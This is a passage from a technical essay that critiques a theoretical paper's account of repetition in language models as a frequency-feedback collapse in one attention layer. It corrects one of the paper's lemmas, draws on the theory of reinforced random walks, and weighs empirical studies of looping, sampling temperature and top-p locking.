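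Lemma 5.3 also states that the expected ratio of weak to strong tokens goes to zero. The proof replaces the expectation of $m_2/(1-m_2)$ with $E[m_2]/(1-E[m_2])$, which can be much smaller. If the weak share $m_2$ were 0 in half of all runs and 0.8 in the other half, the average ratio would be 2, but the replacement would give about 0.67. The lemma's claim about the ratio is also true, however. For $p = 0.25$, a direct calculation shows that the expected ratio shrinks by a fraction of at least $1/(6L)$ at each step. These fractions sum to infinity, so the expected ratio goes to zero.

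A standard technique for urn models gives the rate without any of these approximations. We attach an alarm to every token in the text, which rings at random at rate $p$ if the token is weak and $1-p$ if it is strong. Whenever an alarm rings, we append a copy of its token, with its own alarm. The probability that the next ring comes from a weak token is exactly the CCMC probability, so this procedure generates texts with the same probabilities as the layer.

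The two counts now grow independently. After clock time $\tau$ the weak count is close to a random constant times $e^{p\tau}$, and the strong count to another random constant times $e^{(1-p)\tau}$. Eliminating $\tau$ shows that the weak count is close to

$$C\,t^{p/(1-p)}$$

for some random $C$ that is never zero. Dividing by the length of the text gives the rate $t^{-q}$, this time with probability one and from any prompt that contains both tokens. (At $p = 1/2$ the two counts grow at the same speed, which gives the Pólya urn.)

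The lemma needs a constant on the right-hand side. As printed, it states that the expected share is below $t^{-q}$ for large $t$, but from the prompt [1, 2] with $p = 0.25$, $C$ averages about 1.35, so the expected share ends up above $t^{-q}$.

### What a single trajectory can teach

The rarest transitions matter most when a student model fits its weights to one long output. The fit doesn't assume that the base probabilities are the same after both tokens. Learning the probabilities that apply after a weak token therefore requires examples of that token followed by itself as well as by the strong one.

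At step $t$, the last token and the next one are each weak with probability of order $t^{-q}$, so a weak-to-weak transition has probability of order $t^{-2q}$. These probabilities have a finite sum when $q > 1/2$, which means $p < 1/3$. The text then contains only finitely many such transitions, however long it gets, and the student can't recover the weights.

Ildiz and colleagues call this step non-rigorous because it treats an expected share as if it were the share in every run. They support it with a simulation in which the number of weak-to-weak transitions grew faster than the logarithm of the length for $p$ above 1/3, and more slowly for $p$ below 1/3. The alarm argument makes the step rigorous because the weak share is close to $C\,t^{-q}$ in almost every run, so the Borel–Cantelli lemma applies to each run separately.

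At $p = 1/3$, $q$ is 1/2 and the probabilities of weak-to-weak transitions are of order $1/t$. Their sum diverges logarithmically, so these transitions continue forever. The paper wrongly counts $p = 1/3$ among the cases where they eventually stop.

An ordinary Markov chain with $p = 0.25$ would make about 62,500 weak-to-weak transitions in a million steps. The CCMC may make only a handful, nearly all of them early. If it makes none, the fitted weights grow without limit. If it makes a few, the student's estimate settles at a value that depends on chance, and a longer text doesn't correct it.

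Above the threshold, learning is possible but can be extremely slow. With $p = 0.4$, the number of weak-to-weak transitions grows like $t^{1/3}$, and the estimate's error falls like one over the square root of that number, or $t^{-1/6}$. Making the error ten times smaller therefore requires a text a million times longer. Fresh prompts avoid this because the experimenter can make the weak token common again in each one.

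### What the theory of reinforced walks adds

Lemma 5.3 covers only two tokens, with the same base probabilities after either one. Theorems about the vertex-reinforced random walk cover more general cases. In general, this walk moves from point $i$ to point $j$ with probability proportional to $R_{ij}$ times the number of visits to $j$ so far, where $R$ is a fixed matrix of non-negative numbers. If $R$ contains the base probabilities, this is the CCMC rule. Multiplying a whole row of $R$ by a positive constant doesn't change the walk, because the rule rescales the probabilities from each point to sum to 1.

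Pemantle, in *Vertex-Reinforced Random Walk*, analysed the case where $R$ is symmetric. Over a short stretch of a very long walk the shares $v$ hardly change, so the process behaves like an ordinary Markov chain, and the shares drift towards that chain's long-run frequencies. Pemantle showed that this drift never lowers the quantity

$$H(v) = \sum_{i,j} R_{ij}\,v_i v_j,$$

which is the average of $R_{ij}$ over pairs of tokens drawn at random from the text. When the off-diagonal entries are positive, the shares approach the set of points where the drift is zero. They have a positive chance of ending at an isolated local maximum of $H$ and, under conditions that hold in the examples below, no chance of ending at an unstable point.

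Two symmetric examples show how much the base chain matters. In the first, each of two tokens is followed by itself with base probability 0.2 and by the other with 0.8. If token 1 has share $x$, then $H = 0.2 + 1.2x(1-x)$, which is largest at $x = 1/2$. Pemantle's theorems then imply that, with probability one, both tokens survive with equal shares. At a share of 0.6, token 1 makes up only about 54% of new draws, so its share falls back towards one half.

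If each token instead follows itself with probability 0.8, $H = 0.8 - 1.2x(1-x)$, which is smallest at $x = 1/2$ and largest at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. A token with a share of 0.6 now makes up about 66% of new draws, so its share grows. With probability one, one of the tokens takes over, and which one depends on chance in the early draws. In Lemma 5.3, by contrast, the strong token takes over from any prompt containing both.

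The losing token's decline follows a similar law in both cases. Benaïm and Tarrès (2008), in *Dynamics of Vertex-Reinforced Random Walks*, also work with symmetric $R$. Suppose that token $w$ follows itself more readily than it leads to any other token. Their result then implies that, with positive probability, $w$ takes over and the count of each other token $i$ grows like

$$t^{R_{wi}/R_{ww}}.$$

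For the chain in Lemma 5.3, rescaling the rows makes $R$ symmetric, and the exponent is $p/(1-p)$, as in the alarm argument. In the 0.8 example the exponent is 1/4, so the loser occurs only around 30 times in a million steps, up to a constant factor. The probability of a loser-to-loser transition falls like $t^{-3/2}$, which has a finite sum, so a single trajectory is again not enough to recover the weights. In the 0.2 example every transition keeps occurring at a steady rate, so one long text should be enough.

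With three or more tokens, the number of winners can itself depend on luck. One of Pemantle's examples uses

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 & 4 \\ 1 & 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Either token 1 dominates alone or tokens 2 and 3 share the text equally, and both outcomes have positive probability. In another example, the diagonal is zero, so no token can follow itself, and all other moves have equal weight. All tokens then end up with equal shares, so the two tokens that dominate in the second simulation by Ildiz and colleagues must do so because of the unequal base probabilities as well as the zero diagonal.

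In attention, $R_{ij}$ can be the exponentiated score $\exp(e_j^\top W e_i)$, so the symmetry requirement holds when the weight matrix $W$ is symmetric. Trained or randomly chosen weights are generally not symmetric. Pemantle conjectured that the shares would approach the zero-drift points even without symmetry. In *Vertex-Reinforced Random Walks and a Conjecture of Pemantle*, Benaïm (1997) proved this for positive matrices that become symmetric when each row is multiplied by a suitable number. These include every two-token chain with positive entries. But he disproved the general conjecture with a three-token counterexample.

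In one version of his counterexample, token 1 leads to tokens 1, 2 and 3 with base probabilities of about 0.36, 0.18 and 0.45, and the other two tokens follow the same pattern in rotation. When token 1 dominates, token 3 is its most likely successor and gradually replaces it. Token 2 then replaces token 3, and token 1 replaces token 2. With positive probability, this cycle continues forever, with longer and longer periods of dominance, and the frequencies never settle. With these numbers, they can also settle at one third each. So the tokens that dominate a text at one point may not dominate it later, and no theorem guarantees that they will for a general base chain.

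### A different collapse, across layers

*Consensus is all you get* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and Tabuada, 2025) uses similar language for a different phenomenon. It studies how the vectors at different positions change as a fixed text passes through many attention layers, and proves that they converge to a common value under several sets of conditions on the weights.

To test this, they fed the outputs of GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 2.7B back through the same models to imitate extra depth, using 100 random prompts of 200 tokens. The vectors lined up even with the feed-forward layers included. This alignment requires depth but no generation, whereas distribution collapse requires a growing text and can happen in a single layer with fixed token embeddings.

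## Whether this explains repetition in language models

Ildiz and colleagues write in the abstract that distribution collapse gives "a mathematical explanation" of why modern language models tend to produce repetitive text. Later in the paper, they say they characterise the conditions under which repetition "becomes inevitable in self-attention models".

Ildiz, Oymak and colleagues prove their theorems for one simplified layer, and their only evidence from a real language model is a single answer from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. When they asked it what a large language model is, GPT-2 started to answer but soon got stuck repeating one sentence for the rest of the sample.

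### The GPT-2 sample

The repeated sentence begins "A language should be able to represent the language in a way that is ...". The word "the" comes first before "language" and then before "rules", and "language" comes first before "should" and then before "in".

The CCMC's next-token probabilities depend only on the last token and the token counts. In a long text, one more copy of the sentence hardly changes the counts, so the probabilities are essentially the same after both occurrences of "the". If the CCMC chooses "language" after "the" with probability $a$, it gets both choices right with probability at most $a(1-a)$, which is at most 1/4. The same limit applies to the two words after "language". Even if every other word were certain, the CCMC would write the sentence correctly at most one time in 16, and ten times in a row at most about once in a trillion attempts. It would be about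 as likely to write "A language in a way that is consistent with the language should be able to represent the rules".

With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the CCMC can't produce the sentence even once. If "language" is more probable than "rules" after the first "the", its count goes up by one while the count of "rules" stays the same, so "language" is again more probable after the second "the".

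The sample also has no dominant token. Each copy has 19 tokens, counting the full stop, and the two most common, "the" and "language", make up only about 11% each. A CCMC can repeat a long cycle if each token in its base chain is nearly always followed by one particular token, but an ordinary chain with those probabilities would cycle too, without feedback from counts. Frequency feedback can therefore explain why a few common tokens crowd out the rest, but not why many words repeat in a fixed order.

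If each sentence counts as one token, GPT-2's output does look like one token taking over, and Ildiz and colleagues could defend the comparison that way. But the theorems don't cover this version, because GPT-2's attention gives weights to tokens, not whole sentences.

### What positions, layers and limits on length would change

Adding position information could let the model reproduce this loop. Each copy has 19 tokens, so the correct next token is always 18 places before the current one. A head that put nearly all its weight on that distance would copy the loop, but it would fail on loops of other lengths. Favouring recent tokens doesn't help, because the latest "language" is closer than the latest "rules" at both occurrences of "the".

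Adding layers is a more general solution. Two tokens of context are enough here, since "represent the" leads to "language" and "with the" leads to "rules". *Transformers on Markov Data* proved that a model with three layers can track such contexts. The model can then repeat the sentence by matching them, so its next token no longer depends on token counts alone.

A finite context window, by contrast, makes collapse more certain. The simplified layer can only output tokens that are in the window, so a token can never return once its last copy leaves. If all base probabilities are non-zero, one token eventually fills the window permanently. This includes base chains that keep two tokens at equal shares when the context is unlimited, although for them the time to collapse grows roughly exponentially with the window size. Ordinary transformers give every token a non-zero probability, so a lost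 token can come back.

Real models can also stop by generating an end-of-text token. The simplified layer can do so only if the prompt already contains one. Suppose the prompt contains a single end token and the text is nearly all one other token, which leads to itself with base probability 0.5 and to the end token with base probability 0.05. When the text is $L$ tokens long, the chance of stopping at the next step is about $0.1/L$, so the text has about a 50% chance of growing a thousandfold without stopping. A trained model, however, can learn to end a text at any length.

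### Words that many other words lead to

*A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (Fu, Lam and colleagues, 2020) gives an earlier explanation that doesn't involve feedback. It approximates a language model by an ordinary Markov chain that stops when it reaches an end-of-sentence token. It defines a word's inflow as the sum of the probabilities of moving to it from every word, and derives an upper bound on repetition that grows with inflow. When many words lead to the same word, the text easily returns to it and can then repeat the same loop.

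To test this, they merged high-inflow pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens and trained a transformer on Wikipedia text. Between 18% and 20% of the words it generated had appeared shortly before, compared with about 23% for a model with ordinary tokens and a standard sampling method.

Fu and colleagues conclude that repetition is caused by high-inflow words, not high-frequency words. This doesn't contradict the CCMC, because they mean frequency in the language as a whole, while the CCMC uses frequency in the text so far. The two accounts can be combined. In the two-token example with $p = 0.25$, the strong token has three times the inflow of the weak one. An ordinary chain would give it 75% of the text, and the CCMC's feedback pushes that share towards 100%. Inflow would then help determine which token dominates, and feedback would explain why its share keeps growing. The merging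 experiment supports only the role of inflow.

*Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023), which Fu co-wrote, found that even this part was incomplete by comparing different sets of pairs to merge. The original method merged pairs that made up 31.1% of the training words. Merging only those that were also repetitive in the training text worked about as well, while merging the same number of random high-inflow pairs didn't help. This suggests that repetitive training text contributes to the problem, a factor the CCMC leaves out because it takes the weights as given. Ildiz and colleagues could answer that training data shapes the base chain, and that their theory starts from that chain.

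In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) compared explanations of repetition based on training data with those based on the network. He started each of 17 existing models from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly chose the most probable next token given only the last two. He then counted how many starts ended at a token that leads to itself.

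The share varied widely among models of similar size trained on the same data. It was 46% for Pythia-410m but 1% for both RWKV-430m and Mamba-370m, which don't use standard attention. Attention doesn't explain the gap, though, because the share also differed between two transformers, Pythia-160m (43%) and GPT-Neo-125m (5%). The endpoints were mostly very common tokens, such as the line break. Compared with tokens of similar frequency, the median endpoint was only at the 32nd percentile for inflow.

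These results hardly bear on frequency feedback, because a two-token context leaves almost nothing to count. They do show that a model can get stuck on one token without a long history of repeating it. Ildiz and colleagues could point out that the effect is fragile, because the share fell to zero in four of the six models that Vera Zúñiga tested with a 16-token context.

### Sentences that reinforce themselves

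Ildiz and colleagues cite *Learning to Break the Loop*, by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), as agreeing with their analysis. Xu and colleagues trained a transformer with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then gave it contexts that repeated one sentence up to 100 times. They used 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 made of random tokens.

When the context already contained one copy of the sentence, more than 90% of the sentence's tokens were more probable. Their average probability kept rising with each repetition until it reached a ceiling. This is clear evidence that repetition reinforces itself, but the CCMC predicts a much weaker effect.

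Repeating a whole sentence raises all its tokens' counts together, so their relative frequencies soon stop changing much. If the context is "I love oranges." repeated $n$ times, followed by "I love", and all base probabilities are equal, the CCMC gives "oranges" a probability of about 0.17 for $n = 1$ and 0.24 for $n = 10$, and never more than 0.25. The probability could get close to 1 only if the base chain itself went from "love" to "oranges" almost every time.

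Xu and colleagues also showed that training can reverse the effect. They fine-tuned their model on repeated sentences with a loss that pushed the token probabilities in each copy down to half those in the previous copy. Afterwards, the probability of repeating a sentence fell as the number of copies grew. Under greedy decoding, the share of duplicate sentences dropped from 14.5% to 2.85%.

In the CCMC, an extra copy of a token always raises its odds against the others, whatever the weights. Full transformers can learn to lower those odds, so repetition is not inevitable in them. The best defence of the CCMC as an explanation is that it describes a tendency toward repetition within each attention layer, which other layers can learn to counteract.

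### Whole models as Markov chains

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) treats a language model, with all its layers, as an ordinary Markov chain. Each state is a whole context, of any length up to the maximum. With a vocabulary of three tokens and a context window of four, there are $3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120$ states. The chain has a unique stationary distribution, so the long-run frequencies don't depend on the prompt. The chain takes longer to reach this distribution when the window is larger.

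With a finite window, once a single token fills the window, the CCMC repeats it forever, and chance can decide which token that is. A real model that samples from its full distribution, by contrast, can always leave a loop eventually, though this may take longer than any practical text. The real model's stationary distribution might still consist largely of repetitive contexts, so the existence of that distribution is not evidence for or against frequency feedback.

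The conclusion of Xu and Fang (2026), in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*, seems to conflict with the CCMC. They prove that, as the context grows, the output of a multi-layer transformer approaches a function of the current token alone, with an average squared error that falls like $1/t$ in the context length $t$. Generation then approaches an ordinary Markov chain on tokens, and repetition corresponds to tokens or short cycles that attract the chain.

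Xu and Fang's limit doesn't depend on the earlier text because they assume that the text is stationary and ergodic, so every long text has the same statistics. Attention averages over the past and then always gives the same summary, which depends on the covariance of the inputs. In the CCMC, different runs can settle at different token shares, as in the Pólya urn, and the next-token probabilities then differ however long the texts become. The theorems don't contradict each other, because the CCMC doesn't satisfy Xu and Fang's assumption.

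That assumption is hard to justify for generated text, since whether a text's statistics settle is part of what a theory of repetition has to explain. Xu and Fang acknowledge that real prompts may not be stationary. They also assume that the inputs have an elliptical distribution, such as a normal distribution, which a finite set of token embeddings can't have exactly. And a chain that depends only on the current token fails the GPT-2 test for the same reason as the CCMC. Ildiz and colleagues can fairly claim that their model keeps some influence from earlier tokens, which Xu and Fang's limit removes, even if token counts record that influence too crudely.

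### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, have made repetition a practical problem again. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

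With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while its teacher, the larger model that generated its training data, looped in only 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped 51% of the time on hard problems and 13% on easy ones. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause. When a model can't identify the next useful step, it spreads probability over many candidates, and an easy step such as restating a fact can become the most likely choice.

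They also found that models gave a loop higher probability the longer it continued, and studied this in small transformers trained to find paths through graphs. When 0.1% of the training examples were endless loops, the probability of returning to the start rose towards 1 as a loop went on. Without those examples, it stayed roughly constant. This supports the idea that feedback makes loops worse, but suggests that the feedback comes from training and not from attention alone. Ildiz and colleagues could again reply that training had taught the network without loop examples to cancel the effect of the counts.

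In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built 700 tasks designed to cause loops, including long calculations and logic puzzles. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of them. With thinking turned on, the closed models Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, looped on about 5%, and neither looped on contest mathematics problems.

Their numerical loops match the CCMC best, because a single token takes over. While computing a square root, for example, a model may write so many zeros that they fill the recent context, and then keep writing zeros. In loops of whole statements, however, the model first wrote different sentences with much the same meaning, often after failing to make progress, and only later repeated one exactly. Token counts can't explain why the meaning repeated before the wording did.

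Duan and colleagues also measured attention during loops, which is the closest any of these studies comes to the mechanism in the CCMC. They found that the repeated tokens received a growing share of attention as a loop continued. They attribute this to the models' focus on recent text, which the repetition gradually fills, whereas the basic CCMC gives old and new copies equal weight.

### How sampling keeps a loop going

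The CCMC and real models respond differently to temperature, a setting that controls how random sampling is. At temperature $T$, the odds between two tokens are raised to the power $1/T$, so temperatures near zero approach greedy decoding. For two tokens in the CCMC, the critical temperature is 1. One token eventually takes over at any lower temperature, even if their base probabilities are equal. Both keep appearing if the temperature is above 1. For example, if the weak token has base probability $p = 0.25$ and $T = 1.5$, its share settles at 10%.

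Pipis and colleagues tested temperatures from 0 to 1, where the two-token CCMC predicts collapse unless $T = 1$ and the base probabilities are equal. In the models they tested, loops became less common as the temperature rose and had largely disappeared near 1. The best defence of the CCMC is that its collapse can be very slow, so a response of 30,000 tokens may be too short to show it. But slow collapse makes it hard to explain loops that start within a few dozen tokens, as in the GPT-2 sample.

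In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) studied why models stay in a loop after it has started. They repeated sentences and other short passages up to 200 times in the contexts of eleven open models and calculated the probability of continuing the loop at each token. The log-odds of continuing rose steeply over the first few copies and then, in most models, kept rising slowly. After 200 copies, the median log-odds ranged from 6 (a probability of about 99.8%) to 18, depending on the model.

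Many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability such as 0.9. If the next token of the loop has a probability of at least 0.9, every other token is removed and the model cannot leave the loop at that point. With a cut-off of 0.9, 71% to 100% of the test passages, depending on the model, were still locked in this way at every token during the last ten copies, compared with none without the cut-off.

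Locking isn't necessary for a long loop, however. Chen and Wang also let two models write structured text, such as tables, without a cut-off. Some runs still looped until they reached the length limit, especially at lower temperatures, which agrees with the earlier studies:

| Study and measure | Less random | More random |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues: words that had occurred shortly before | 59% (greedy) | 12% (full sampling) |
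| Xu and colleagues: duplicate four-word sequences | 44% (greedy) | 1.4% (top-p 0.9) |
| Chen and Wang: Qwen3-4B runs looping to the limit | 15% ($T = 0.6$) | 7% ($T = 1$) |
| Chen and Wang: Llama-3.1-8B runs looping to the limit | 11% ($T = 0.6$) | 0% ($T = 1$) |

The rising log-odds support self-reinforcement in general, but the CCMC does not easily explain them. The contexts consisted almost entirely of the repeated passage, so the relative token frequencies barely changed after the first few copies.

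Ildiz and colleagues do have a good reply. Language models often place much of their attention on the first token of a text, and that token occurs only once. Suppose a head in a later layer attends to earlier passages that match the current one, and gives the first token 20 times as much weight as each match. If we ignore all other positions, the matches together receive 5% of the attention after one copy, 50% after 20 and 91% after 200, so the head would copy the loop more and more strongly. This is the CCMC's rule applied to matching passages instead of single tokens, and it would preserve the order of the words. However, this model differs from the one in their theorems, and none of these experiments tested it directly.
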